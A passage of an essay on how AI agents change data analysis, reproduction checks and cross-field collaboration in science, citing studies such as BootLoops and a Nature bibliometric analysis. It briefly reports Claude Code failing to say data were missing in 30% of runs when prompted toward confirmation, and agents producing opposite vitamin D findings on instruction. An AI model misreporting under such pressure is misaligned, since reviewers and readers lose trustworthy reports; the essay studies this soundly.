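The survey also shows why it isn't enough for each scientist to be honest. Suppose 500 teams each test one pair of unrelated variables and report the result faithfully. About 25 will get a significant result, and those teams are more likely to publish. Each team ran only one test, so none sees a reason to correct for multiple testing. Reviewers could apply a correction only if they knew about the other 475 teams, and they already have too many papers to read.

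### Agents told to refute

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that AI's success in programming gives people the wrong idea about science. When an agent writes a faulty program, running it usually reveals the fault, so each attempt rules out some wrong versions. Reanalysing a dataset provides no comparable check, and each new model adds another explanation that fits the data. Ruling explanations out requires a new experiment, designed so that competing explanations predict different results.

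To show how easy it is to generate such stories, they gave two agents NHANES data from 2017–2018. One had to show that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to show no relationship. Both had to stay within accepted methods, and both succeeded. The first found that depression scores, on a 27-point scale, were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no association (p = 0.855).

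These results conflict less than the p-values suggest. Expressed in the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect that small. An effect of 0.045 points would hardly matter to a patient even if it were real. The experiment still supports Fa and Culjak's main point, because a newspaper would report the two results as opposites, but readers would learn more by comparing the estimates than by checking which result was significant.

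They propose that scientists treat an agent's output as a hypothesis until an experiment has tested it. In studies without experiments, every claim would come with a serious attempt to refute it. The agent that did the analysis would also propose other explanations and run the checks most likely to expose confounding, poor measurement or a lucky choice of method. Authors would submit a package that anyone can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Scientists have always known they should do this, but it took time they preferred to spend on the next paper. With agents, trying to refute a claim takes no more time than the original analysis, so there is less excuse for leaving it out.

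In Fa and Culjak's own experiment, however, an agent instructed to find nothing did so using defensible methods. A hostile reviewer can search for a specification that undermines a claim, just as authors can search for one that supports it. For an attempt at refutation to be fair, someone has to set rules about which checks count before seeing the results.

POPPER, an agent that Fa and Culjak discuss, goes some way towards this. It works out what else should be true if a hypothesis is true and tests those implications one after another. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages no more than 1 if there is no real effect. If each test is valid given the earlier results, the system can multiply the e-values together. When no effect exists, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many tests the agent runs. Two tests with e-values of 5 would be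 enough to pass that threshold, since 5 × 5 = 25. In one comparison, POPPER did about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates in a fraction of the time. But it works on existing databases and can still support a false claim if the data are confounded.

Requiring an experiment is also too strict for some fields. Astronomers cannot experiment on stars, but they test theories well by predicting what they will observe next. New observations can serve much of the purpose of an experiment if the prediction comes first. Fa and Culjak expect the problem to shrink once agents can run automated laboratories, but that would apply mainly to fields where robots can do the experiments.

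### Checks that cost almost nothing

The fall in cost that worries Fa and Culjak also makes it easier to check published work. Hall gave Claude his 2020 study of voting by mail and asked it to reproduce the results and add newer elections. The job took under an hour, and all twelve main coefficients matched the originals. In *The 100x Research Institution*, Hall puts the cost at about ten dollars and proposes that every new empirical paper come with proof that an agent has reproduced it from the raw data. Checking the new material took a PhD student several days and revealed some mistakes, including missing elections and the wrong policy change date for one of 30 counties.

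Agents can't yet do this for every paper. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code correctly reproduced 93.4% of individual results and 78.0% of whole papers, while Codex reproduced 62.1% and 35.8%. When a task lacked the necessary data or code, the correct answer was to say so. Claude Code did that every time under a neutral prompt, but only 70% of the time when the prompt pushed for confirmation. A journal that used agents this way would need to word its prompts carefully and not let authors supply them.

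Even if every analysis could be reproduced perfectly, the false discovery rate would stay the same. All 47.5 false findings in the earlier example would reproduce exactly, because anyone who runs the same code on the same data gets the same p-value. Reproducing an analysis can expose coding errors and invented numbers, but it can't identify results that were significant only by chance.

A multiverse analysis reruns a study with many combinations of defensible choices and shows how much the answer varies. Jessica Hullman points out in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that anyone can now run one on a paper by asking Claude Code. She tried it on one of her own papers, about how people label images when shown how uncertain a model is. The agent reproduced the study and varied the models in its analysis far faster than she or a student could have.

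Then it summarised the results as the proportion of models that were significant, which specialists advise against. The models in a multiverse aren't a random sample, so if an agent adds ten slightly different versions of one significant model, the proportion rises without any new evidence. Hullman worries that journals will automate such checks and then treat the scores as a measure of good science, which could also discourage risky ideas that are hard to stress-test.

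*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes a related measure, the m-value. It is the probability that a defensible analysis, drawn from a collection generated by agents, would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. For the immigration study, agents generated the collection for about $100. 40% of the human teams' significant results fell in the most extreme 5% of the collection, compared with about 17% of the agents' own significant results. This suggests that the human teams selected their results to some extent.

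Hullman's objection also applies to the m-value, which depends on which analyses the agents generate. Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding a strongly anti-immigration persona could make an extreme anti-immigration result look typical, even with the same data. Rebuilding the collection with a different agent gave the same classification for 93% of the human results, so the measure is less arbitrary than it might be, but both collections used personas with similar beliefs. A low m-value is a good reason to ask an author why they chose an unusual analysis, but it doesn't prove the finding wrong, because that analysis may be the only one that handles a confounder properly.

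### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration limits flexibility because a scientist who has published a plan can't quietly change it. A detailed plan can leave little room for choice. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one team's written specification from the soccer study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. Agents also make plans easier to follow exactly, since the plan can be a finished program that the scientist tests on dummy data and then runs once on the real data.

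When data already exist, a scientist can look at them before preregistering an analysis. The scientist can have an agent try 50 analyses in the morning and preregister the best one in the afternoon, and nobody else will know. People could always cheat this way, but it used to take them weeks.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a solution for studies that use a language model as the measuring instrument. The scientist preregisters the analysis and runs it on the next model to come out, which nobody can have tried beforehand. Other studies could use the next round of a survey or next year's telescope observations. If an agent found a claim about vitamin D in old NHANES data, for example, the scientist could test it on the next release. This would give trustworthy answers, but the scientist would again have to wait for new measurements, and the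 main attraction of existing data was avoiding that wait.

Gunsilius and colleagues have developed a correction that needs no new data. It uses the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can repeat its work with no memory of the first attempt. After the agent reports an analysis and a p-value, the researcher draws many smaller samples from the dataset, runs the reported analysis on each, and separates the samples that give a p-value at least as low as the original from the rest. The agent then starts afresh on samples from both groups, and the researcher records how often it chooses the same analysis.

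Write p for the original p-value, a₁ for the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis again when the sample looks favourable, and a₀ for the rate when it doesn't. The corrected value is:

p(corrected) = p × a₁ ÷ [p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀]

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in favourable samples and in others, the result didn't influence its choice and p stays the same. If p is 0.03 and the agent chooses the analysis in 60% of favourable samples and 20% of the others, the corrected p is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant.

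In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate down to nearly 5%. It assumes that the agent behaves similarly on smaller samples and chooses the same analysis reasonably often. That is likely when the agent is asked a narrow question but unlikely when it is asked to find something interesting. The correction also covers only the agent's choices, so rerunning the agent won't reveal whether the scientist read the first report, reworded the prompt and tried again.

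A platform like OpenSAFELY, which runs all the code itself, can record every analysis. It could publish the number of tests on each outcome so that readers could correct for multiple testing across teams, which readers of NHANES papers can't do. It could also hold back part of the records and test each preregistered hypothesis on them only once. Archives that let people download everything, such as NHANES and DANDI, can no longer hold back the data they have released, but they could still hold back part of whatever they collect next.

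## How cheap analysis could create unexpected collaborations

A physicist may know a method that would help with a problem an ecologist has worked on for years. Usually neither goes looking for such a match, because the search takes a long time and mostly fails. Suppose a scientist needs three months to learn a stranger's dataset well enough to try a method on it, and one attempt in a hundred works. Each success would take 25 years on average. If an AI agent cut each attempt to an afternoon, a success would take about 50 working days, which some scientists would think worthwhile.

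According to premise 4, the two people will then have a reason to meet, because the ecologist knows which questions are still open and the physicist knows when the method fails. Scientists at several universities and institutes built Denario, an AI research assistant, and they similarly hope it will make research more interdisciplinary, according to the Simons Foundation's *Meet Denario*.

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones explained why such matches get harder to find. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study longer or specialize more, and specialists need teammates. Jones found signs of this in US patent records. Teams of inventors grew by about 17% a decade, inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents, and their age at first patent rose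 by about 0.6 years a decade.

Narrower fields also mean more gaps between fields. Ten specialties form 45 pairs, while twenty form 190, and each scientist can understand both fields in fewer of those pairs.

Jones's account also raises a problem for premise 4. If people form teams because nobody can learn everything, an agent that supplies the missing knowledge gives them less reason to do so. Suppose agents multiply the useful matches between fields by ten. Joint projects would double if a fifth of those matches still needed a second specialist, but would halve if only one in twenty did, even though ten times as much work would cross fields. Only data on how scientists who use AI collaborate can show which effect is larger.

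### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a useful match between two separate groups of papers just by reading them. One group covered Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten so much that the skin turns white and hurts. These papers reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually thick and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, clumped together easily. The other group reported that fish oil thins blood, makes platelets less likely to clump and helps blood vessels relax.

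The two groups of papers did not cite each other. Swanson, who had never treated a patient, connected them in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* and suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. Three years later, a small controlled trial partly supported his guess. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold, but only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, and it never became a standard treatment.

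Swanson reasoned that if A affects B, and B matters in C, then A may matter in C. He later worked with Neil Smalheiser, a neuroscientist whose field was far from his own, to build software that searches for this pattern. But the pattern is very common. Hundreds of foods and drugs affect the blood, and thick blood plays a part in many diseases, so if a program lists every such chain, most of them won't lead to a discovery.

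Language models can search more selectively because they can use a paper's findings as well as its words. The Transmitter's *The next unit of science* gives an example from a system called OpenEval, which linked two papers in the journal *eLife*. Both were about whether a protein called the NMDA receptor is needed for a process that weakens the connection between two neurons depending on when each of them fires. One paper found that the answer depends on the connection. The other, on a different brain circuit, found that the receptor is necessary but works in an unusual way. The papers don't cite each other, but together they suggest that circuits differ both in whether they need the receptor for this process and in how it works.

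I find this less impressive than Swanson's link because the first paper had already reported that the receptor's role varies. But Swanson had to come across both literatures, while a system like OpenEval can go through a whole journal.

### Half a million pairs

An invented example shows what happens when someone tries every combination. Suppose an institute has 1,000 datasets and wants to know which pairs would answer a new question if somebody analysed them together. The number of pairs is:

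1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

If people spent one working day on each pair, checking them all would take about 2,000 person-years, so nobody would start. If an agent can check a pair for $5, checking them all would cost about $2.5 million, which a large funder could afford.

Now suppose that 1 pair in 10,000 is fruitful, and that the agent recognises all the fruitful pairs but also wrongly passes 1% of the others. It would return about 50 real leads and about 5,000 false ones. A 1% error rate is good by most standards, but about 99% of the leads would be false, for the same reason that most positive findings are false when people test unlikely hypotheses.

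Experts would then have to read the 5,000 leads. At a day per lead, that is about 20 person-years of work, and at $500 a day it would cost as much as the computer search. Together, the search and the reading would cost roughly $100,000 for each fruitful pair. That may be a bargain if a pair leads to a new treatment, but the institute would also have to find experts in dozens of fields, and the people able to judge the leads already have too much to read.

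Running the agent a second time helps only if it makes different mistakes. If the errors were independent, a second pass would cut the false leads from 5,000 to about 50, and half of the remaining leads would be real. But an agent that misunderstood a variable the first time may well misunderstand it again. Some discoveries also need three datasets, and a thousand datasets form about 166 million triples, which would cost more than $800 million to check at the same price each.

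Even with cheap agents, it is therefore much more practical to start with one method or question and look for matches than to search everything. Comparing one method with 1,000 datasets takes only 1,000 checks and costs $5,000, and the person who knows the method can throw out many of the bad matches.

### A physicist's toolkit

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, started in this way with a set of methods. *Vibe physics* (March 2026) describes how he wrote a physics paper with Anthropic's model Claude in two weeks instead of the usual year, going through more than 110 drafts. He called Claude tireless and eager to please, but so sloppy that it took an expert to judge whether its work was accurate.

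*Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Schwartz stopped pushing Claude towards the problems that physicists usually choose and let it look for problems that suited its abilities. This led to BootLoops, a collection of programs for exact calculations, which Claude then connected to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields.

*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the toolkit. Claude wrote most of it, including about a hundred programs for particle physics alone, while Schwartz set the targets and standards. The programs calculate every number. Claude only chooses which program to run and writes a new one when one is missing, so it can't put an invented figure in an answer.

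Exact methods matter when small errors grow. Schwartz gives the example of a number sequence whose hundredth term is very close to 6. A computer that keeps 16 digits returns 100 instead, because rounding errors grow about seventeenfold at each step, and it gives no warning that the result is wrong. One of the BootLoops programs tracks the largest possible error and adds digits until it can guarantee the answer.

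The most surprising link is between particle collisions and family trees. Physicists use Feynman integrals to predict the outcome of a collision. These integrals sum over all the momenta that short-lived intermediate particles could carry. A single problem can involve thousands of them, but physicists have found ways to reduce them to a small number from which they can calculate all the others.

Statisticians use a very similar integral to compare hypotheses. The evidence for a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all the values its unknown quantities could take. Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of the exact sequence of tosses is 1/1,024. If every possible bias is equally likely, the average probability is 1/495. The data are about 2.1 times as probable under the second hypothesis, which statisticians regard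 as weak evidence for it.

Nobody has to calculate that average from scratch. After 7 heads in 9 tosses the evidence is 1/360, and one more head multiplies it by 8/11:

1/360 × 8/11 = 1/495

Feynman integrals obey rules of the same kind, though far more complicated ones.

Biologists need the same calculation when they use DNA to work out how species are related. For humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, there are three possible branching orders, each with five unknown branch lengths. To calculate the evidence for each order, biologists average over all possible lengths. In this calculation, the number of DNA sites showing each pattern plays the same role as the power of a particle's term in a Feynman integral, so a program Claude had written to find rules for Feynman integrals worked on family trees without changes.

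For thirty years, biologists have estimated this evidence by random sampling. BootLoops gives it as an exact fraction, but so far only for four or five species and fairly simple models of how DNA changes. The computation required rises steeply with more species, and many studies compare dozens or hundreds. For those studies, the exact fractions are probably most useful for checking whether the sampling programs give the right answers in small cases.

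### Counting trees in Panama

In ecology, BootLoops offers a way to calculate the predictions of neutral theory, which Stephen Hubbell set out in a 2001 book. For decades, researchers have measured every tree in a 50-hectare forest plot on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. One widely used set of counts contains 21,457 trees from 225 species, many of them rare. Ecologists would normally expect the strongest competitors to crowd out the others. The island's diversity led Hubbell to propose neutral theory as a simpler explanation, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Key to Species Diversity May Be in Their Similarities*.

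In neutral theory, every tree has the same chance of dying and of leaving offspring, whatever its species. When a tree dies, an immigrant from the surrounding forest replaces it with probability m. Otherwise, the offspring of another tree on the plot takes its place. A second parameter, θ, measures how diverse the surrounding forest is. Species become common or rare by chance, and immigration keeps bringing in new ones.

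Early tests of the theory relied mainly on simulations or on the average number of species at each level of abundance. In *A new sampling formula for neutral biodiversity* (2005), the ecologist Rampal Etienne derived the exact probability of a complete set of counts:

P(counts) = [J! ÷ (∏nᵢ × ∏Φⱼ!)] × [θ^S ÷ (I)_J] × Σ K(A) × I^A ÷ (θ)_A

J is the number of trees, S is the number of species, nᵢ is the number of trees in species i, and Φⱼ is the number of species with exactly j trees. I is a measure of immigration, equal to m(J − 1) ÷ (1 − m). (x)_y means the product x(x + 1)(x + 2) and so on, with y factors. A is the number of immigrants from which the trees on the plot descend. Because A is unknown, the formula sums over every possible value from S to J. K(A) counts the ways A immigrants could have produced these trees.

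The formula is easier to follow for two trees. They belong to the same species if they descend from one immigrant, or if they descend from two immigrants that happened to be of the same species:

P(same species) = 1 ÷ (I + 1) + [I ÷ (I + 1)] × [1 ÷ (θ + 1)]

The values that fit Barro Colorado best are about 48 for θ and 0.09 for m, so an immigrant replaces about one dead tree in eleven. I is then about 2,100, and two trees picked at random have about a 2% chance of belonging to the same species.

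The theory fits the island's counts well, even though it ignores nearly everything ecologists know about trees. Chave (2004), in *Neutral theory and community ecology*, concluded that it predicts many of the basic patterns of biodiversity, and Quanta Magazine counts the survival of rare species among the theory's greatest successes. But a good fit is weak support if other theories fit equally well. In 2003, *Nature* published two papers that compared neutral theory with a log-normal curve, a standard statistical shape that assumes nothing about immigration, and they disagreed about which fitted better. Species on the plot also die and reproduce at quite different rates, which contradicts the theory's assumption of equality.

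Schwartz points out that researchers usually approximate the neutral-theory probability by simulation, although it follows an exact rule much like the one for coin tosses. The BootLoops paper describes this link but reports no ecological result. Even a perfect calculation might not have interested many ecologists, because Etienne had already given them an exact formula and extra precision can't distinguish two theories that make almost the same predictions about one forest. James O'Dwyer, an ecologist at the University of Illinois, had instead been asking why a theory that leaves out so much works so well. An agent could read every paper on neutral theory and still offer O'Dwyer a faster way to compute the probability rather than help with his question.

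### Correct but unremarkable

According to Anthropic's introduction to Schwartz's account, the links Claude found were "often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first". Schwartz then worked with experts in those fields to steer the project towards questions they cared about.

The half-million-pairs example divides leads into real and false, so it leaves out leads like these, which are correct but dull and pass every technical check. In physics, BootLoops can test its own answers very strictly. Schwartz used it to find formulas for thirty Feynman integrals, and each formula had to match a separate calculation to at least 30 digits at points not used to find it. Fifteen of the formulas were already known, and all fifteen agreed with the published versions. A program has no comparable test for whether an ecologist will find a lead interesting.

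The need for that judgement is the best argument that easier analysis will bring people together. Schwartz could judge Claude's physics alone but needed biologists to judge its biology, and needed them sooner because Claude had produced so many links.

*BootLoops* lists eleven companion papers on ten subjects, not counting those on physics, pure mathematics and the software itself. They give some idea of how often this led to joint work.

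| Subject | Coauthors |
|---|---|
| Family trees of species (two papers) | Scott Edwards, Paul Lewis |
| Whether data come from one population or several | Subhabrata Sen |
| Bursts of gene activity in single cells | Martin Hemberg |
| Gene variants under natural selection | Michael Desai |
| The rise of oxygen in the atmosphere | David Johnston |
| Error rates of clinical trial designs | None |
| Medicare's star ratings | None |
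| The US ozone standard | None |
| Shared authorship in the Federalist Papers, Shakespeare and the Bible | None |
| The Voynich manuscript | None |

Half the subjects have a coauthor. Three of the solo subjects are mostly about applying a stated procedure correctly, which an outsider can do alone. For example, the ozone rule drops the final digits of a reading instead of rounding them, so a site at 70.9 parts per billion meets a limit of 70. But specialists have failed for a century to decipher the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script, and one of them might have had many comments on a solo paper about it. People who aren't coauthors also help. The paper thanks 23 people, including O'Dwyer, for advice and collaboration.

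Lewis is a particularly good partner for the work on family trees because he helped develop one of the sampling methods that the exact fractions can now test. An agent could have supplied the method's formula, but Lewis probably knows of problems with the method that no one has written down.

It is less clear that these people would have remained strangers without Claude. At least four of the six coauthors, Edwards, Sen, Desai and Johnston, work at Harvard, as Schwartz does. Claude may have given Schwartz a useful reason to contact colleagues elsewhere on campus, but a scientist at a small college who found the same links would have had fewer people to ask.

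The story also comes from its main subject, and Anthropic published it and paid for the project. Schwartz writes that BootLoops isn't an official Anthropic project and that the company doesn't endorse the results, and the toolkit works with other companies' models. I trust the part about unremarkable links more than the rest, since it makes neither Schwartz nor Claude look good. The account shows that a search of this kind can lead to joint papers with people from other fields, but we can't infer much about how often that would happen to someone else, because scientists whose agents found only dull links have no reason to write about it. A list of all the links Claude proposed, with the experts' opinion of each, would help more than another success story. Readers could use it to replace the invented rates in the half-million-pairs example with real ones.

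### Whether unusual combinations are worth the trouble

People carried methods between fields long before AI. *The impact of switching research fields* (Berkowitz, 2021) describes how Karissa Sanbonmatsu moved from plasma physics to biophysics. She trained in plasma physics and joined Los Alamos National Laboratory to work on space physics and laser fusion, then used transferable skills to change fields. Enough scientists have made similar moves for researchers to study how such work turns out.

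*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) is the largest study of this kind. It covers tens of millions of papers and patents from the life sciences, the physical sciences and technology. Shi and Evans described each paper by its keywords, which show what it is about, and by the journals it cites, which show what its authors have read. A statistical model learned which keywords and journals tend to appear together and predicted which combinations would appear in future. A paper counted as surprising if the model had given its combination a low probability.

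Surprising papers were more likely to be among the 10% most cited. They came most often from scientists who solved a problem in a distant field and published the solution for that field's readers. A typical case would be a physicist who publishes on family trees in a biology journal.

Since the study defines success as reaching the top 10%, an average paper has a 10% chance. Even if an unusual combination tripled that chance, 70% of such papers would fall short. An earlier study, *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013), found a smaller effect. Among 17.9 million papers, those that mixed mostly conventional sources with a few unusual ones reached the top 5% about 9% of the time, nearly double the usual rate. Teams were also about 38% more likely than single authors to use this mixture, which gives some support to premise 4.

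Neither study shows what would happen if many more scientists tried unusual combinations. Both include only published or patented work, so they miss the failed attempts, and an outsider's paper may have to be better than an insider's to get past sceptical reviewers. Agents will also tend to suggest whatever is easy to try, while the combinations that succeeded in the past may have been those that took years of effort.

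Other research finds that the benefits are uneven. In *Unlocking the Secrets of Interdisciplinary Research*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues studied more than a million articles and found that the value of mixing fields depended on the discipline, the effort needed to combine the ideas, and how knowledge spread over time. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), which Jones co-wrote, is more discouraging. Across millions of papers and patents, the further scientists moved from their own earlier work, the less impact the new work had on average, and this penalty has grown over the past five decades.

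The results are compatible. Most people who move into a distant field do worse there, but a few do something nobody in the field would have thought of, and those few make up much of the group Shi and Evans found at the top. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* suggests a reason. Insiders are often better at working out a theory in detail but get attached to it, while outsiders know less but are more willing to abandon a theory.

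A partnership can combine the two. When Schwartz works with Edwards and Lewis, nobody has to change fields, because the biologists choose the question and already know what their colleagues have tried. The penalty for moving into a new field should therefore be smaller than for a physicist working alone. Scientists may still be tempted to use an agent instead of a partner, because an agent that has read the biology literature can answer a physicist's questions immediately, while Edwards has other work to do.

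## Whether scientists who use AI collaborate more or less

The rival prediction to premise 4 is that easier data analysis will end partnerships between neighboring fields. An agent that can answer a physicist's questions about biology can also do a biologist's statistics, so the biologist would no longer need a statistician as a coauthor.

AI could end some collaborations while creating others. Suppose a hundred biology labs each publish one paper a year, written by four biologists and a statistician. AI agents then replace the statistician in thirty labs. In ten others, an agent finds a useful link to physics, and a physicist joins the team. The average team shrinks from 5 people to 4.8, and the number of papers with authors from more than one field falls from 100 to 70. Anyone who looked only at these two figures would miss the ten labs that gained a partner they would never have found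 before.

### Genomics in six weeks

Jack Scannell, who runs a biotech company that had about two and a half full-time staff, did without a specialist when the company wanted to know whether its drug targets made sense. If people born with an unusual version of a protein get a disease more or less often than others, a drug that acts on that protein is more likely to work. Public databases hold this kind of evidence for tens of millions of genetic variants, but they label their columns differently, so a newcomer has to write a lot of code before learning anything.

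Scannell told the AI consultant Raminderpal Singh that ChatGPT wrote usable scripts but lost track of how they fitted together, so fixing one broke the next. On Singh's advice, Scannell switched to Claude and had a working set of programs in six weeks. Claude proposed a plan and wrote the code, but Scannell ran it, so Claude was an assistant and not quite an agent.

Scannell's best precaution, taken from laboratory practice, was to always include some genes with a strong known link to the disease and some that should have had none. When an analysis finds no link between a gene and a disease, the gene may be irrelevant or the code may be broken. If the genes with a known link didn't show up, something was wrong with the analysis. Scannell also found information about drug targets that wouldn't have turned up in papers, which is a small piece of evidence for premise 3.

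It is less clear that a bioinformatician lost a partnership, because a company that small might have gone without the analysis. Scannell also had a neuroscience doctorate, had written analysis code in the 1990s and had read genomics papers for years.

A randomised experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble gives better evidence that AI can stand in for a colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes how researchers assigned 776 of the company's professionals to work on real product problems, alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as teams without it. Inventing a product is quite different from testing a hypothesis, but the random assignment makes it likely that AI improved their work.

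Scannell's background probably mattered a lot, judging by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated how well each user understood the task, regardless of their job, so an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. A session was a "verified success" if the user got what they wanted and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as code passing its tests.

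On similar tasks, novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions and abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble. Users rated intermediate or higher reached verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions and abandoned 5% to 7% of those that ran into trouble. Profession mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

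An agent therefore seems to make up for a user's lack of programming skill much better than for a lack of subject knowledge. A physicist who turns to ecology has programming skills, which the agent already provides, but not the knowledge of ecology that the user has to supply. But most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a physicist who spends a few months learning the basics might do nearly as well as an ecologist by this measure. If so, the physicist would need an ecologist's help mainly at the start.

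In science, the measure may overstate how well people with only a working knowledge of a subject do, because code that passes its tests can still compare the wrong groups, and often only a specialist would notice. The ratings also counted whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user as one sign of expertise, so a session that went badly for some other reason could have made the user look like a novice.

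### Forty-one million papers

Publication records can show whether scientists who use AI work with fewer people. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to early 2025 in their *Nature* study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. The papers covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team excluded computer science and mathematics because many papers in those fields develop AI rather than use it.

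The team trained BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, to pick out AI papers from a set of 41 million using their titles and abstracts. Its first training examples came from AI journals and conferences. To check the results, three experts labelled each of 1,320 papers without seeing the model's classifications. The model scored 0.875 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

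Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders, defined as the last author on a paper, 1.37 years sooner. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools first, which could explain these differences. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage in papers and citations when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

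The AI papers also had fewer authors.

| Average number per paper | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 |
| All authors | 6.90 | 5.57 |

Papers that use AI have smaller teams, mostly because they have fewer junior researchers, and it looks like AI is replacing people. But the table compares different papers, not the same labs before and after they adopted AI. Papers that use AI are often mostly computational, and computational projects don't need people to care for lab animals. For much of the period, a biologist who wanted to use machine learning also had to learn it or find someone who knew it, which should have made teams larger. The difference in team size may therefore come mainly from the kind of project.

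The finding that gave the paper its title is that AI papers cover less ground. The team turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which places papers on similar subjects close together. It then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from the same field, and measured how far each batch spread out:

Knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, and c is the average position of the batch, so the knowledge extent is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. Over 1,000 draws, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, which means that a typical batch of them covers slightly less ground than a batch of the same size without AI. The figure is not the share of topics that scientists abandoned. The measure depends on a single outlying paper in each batch, but AI papers were also less spread out on a second measure that takes account of all the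 papers.

AI papers were concentrated in topics with plentiful data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding explained almost none of this concentration. We would expect this pattern if analysis becomes easier but measurement doesn't.

### What "engagement" measures

Hao and colleagues also report that AI reduces "scientists' engagement with one another by 22%". This sounds like a fall in collaboration, but the calculation doesn't involve coauthors at all. It starts from one paper, takes all the later papers that cite it, and counts how many of those cite each other:

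Engagement = k ÷ [n(n − 1) ÷ 2] × 100%

In this formula, n is the number of citing papers and k is the number of pairs of those papers in which one cites the other. If ten papers cite a study of protein shapes, they form 45 pairs. If 9 of those pairs contain a citation, engagement is 20%. If engagement then fell by 22%, about 7 pairs would contain a citation.

Two scientists can cite each other for decades without meeting. A new partnership can even lower the rate at which papers using the same method cite each other. For example, if an ecologist and a physicist apply a method from particle physics to forests, their paper will cite the method but probably none of the physics papers that also use it.

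Hao and colleagues think that AI papers attract "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work on the same popular problem without building on one another's results. Another possibility is that AI methods are useful in unrelated fields. Someone who counts cells and someone who maps glaciers may both cite the same method for recognising shapes but have no reason to cite each other. The study gives this explanation some support, because an AI paper and the papers that cite it cover a 3.46% wider range of topics than a non-AI paper and the papers that cite it.

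The team infers duplicated work from the finding that the most similar pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were much more alike than the most similar pairs that did. But the sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation as with one, and the closest match in a larger group will tend to be closer anyway.

The study's main limitation is its age. Its data end in early 2025, before most scientists had used a data-analysis agent. The most common methods in it include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which were in use long before ChatGPT. The figures for the years since ChatGPT follow the older pattern, but Hao and colleagues call that part of the analysis preliminary. They have good evidence about machine learning in science, but much less about agents that write analysis code.

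### What agents suggest

Language models may also narrow research if they give everyone similar ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave agents sets of five related papers and asked for new research ideas. Five agent designs and five language models produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Within each area, the agents' ideas were on average 7.5% less varied than human papers. The ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human work did, although agents in one design were instructed to produce something "unlike anything seen before".

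Four of the five models were fairly small, but size probably doesn't fully explain the lower variety, since the ideas from the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, were the least varied, about 11% less varied than human papers. But the comparison with later human work is a little unfair to the agents, because any paper that cited one of the five counted as a follow-up, and scientists often cite a paper in passing while writing about something else.

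About 90% of the agents' ideas included a method that was absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% included a new question. Matching an old question with a new method is what premise 4 requires, provided the scientist then contacts someone who knows the method instead of asking the agent to run it.

Scientists who get similar ideas from AI could also become competitors instead of partners. Suppose 200 labs that study pancreatic cancer ask the same agent what to try next, and 40 get the same suggestion. Those 40 would have more reason to hurry than to talk to one another. In Google's survey, nearly half the scientists said AI encouraged them towards safer projects, which would make this crowding worse.

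### Papers with fewer authors

The share of papers with a single author fell for decades, but Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, found that the decline stopped around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and has partly reversed. The main analysis covers journal and conference papers in 26 fields, and in 23 of them the share either began to rise or declined more slowly. In mathematics, psychology and computer science, the yearly change in the share rose by about 1.7 percentage points. For example, a share that had been falling by one point a year would begin to rise by 0.7 points a year.

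The trend hardly changed in chemistry and physics, which makes sense if AI can replace a coauthor who writes code but not one who runs a spectrometer.

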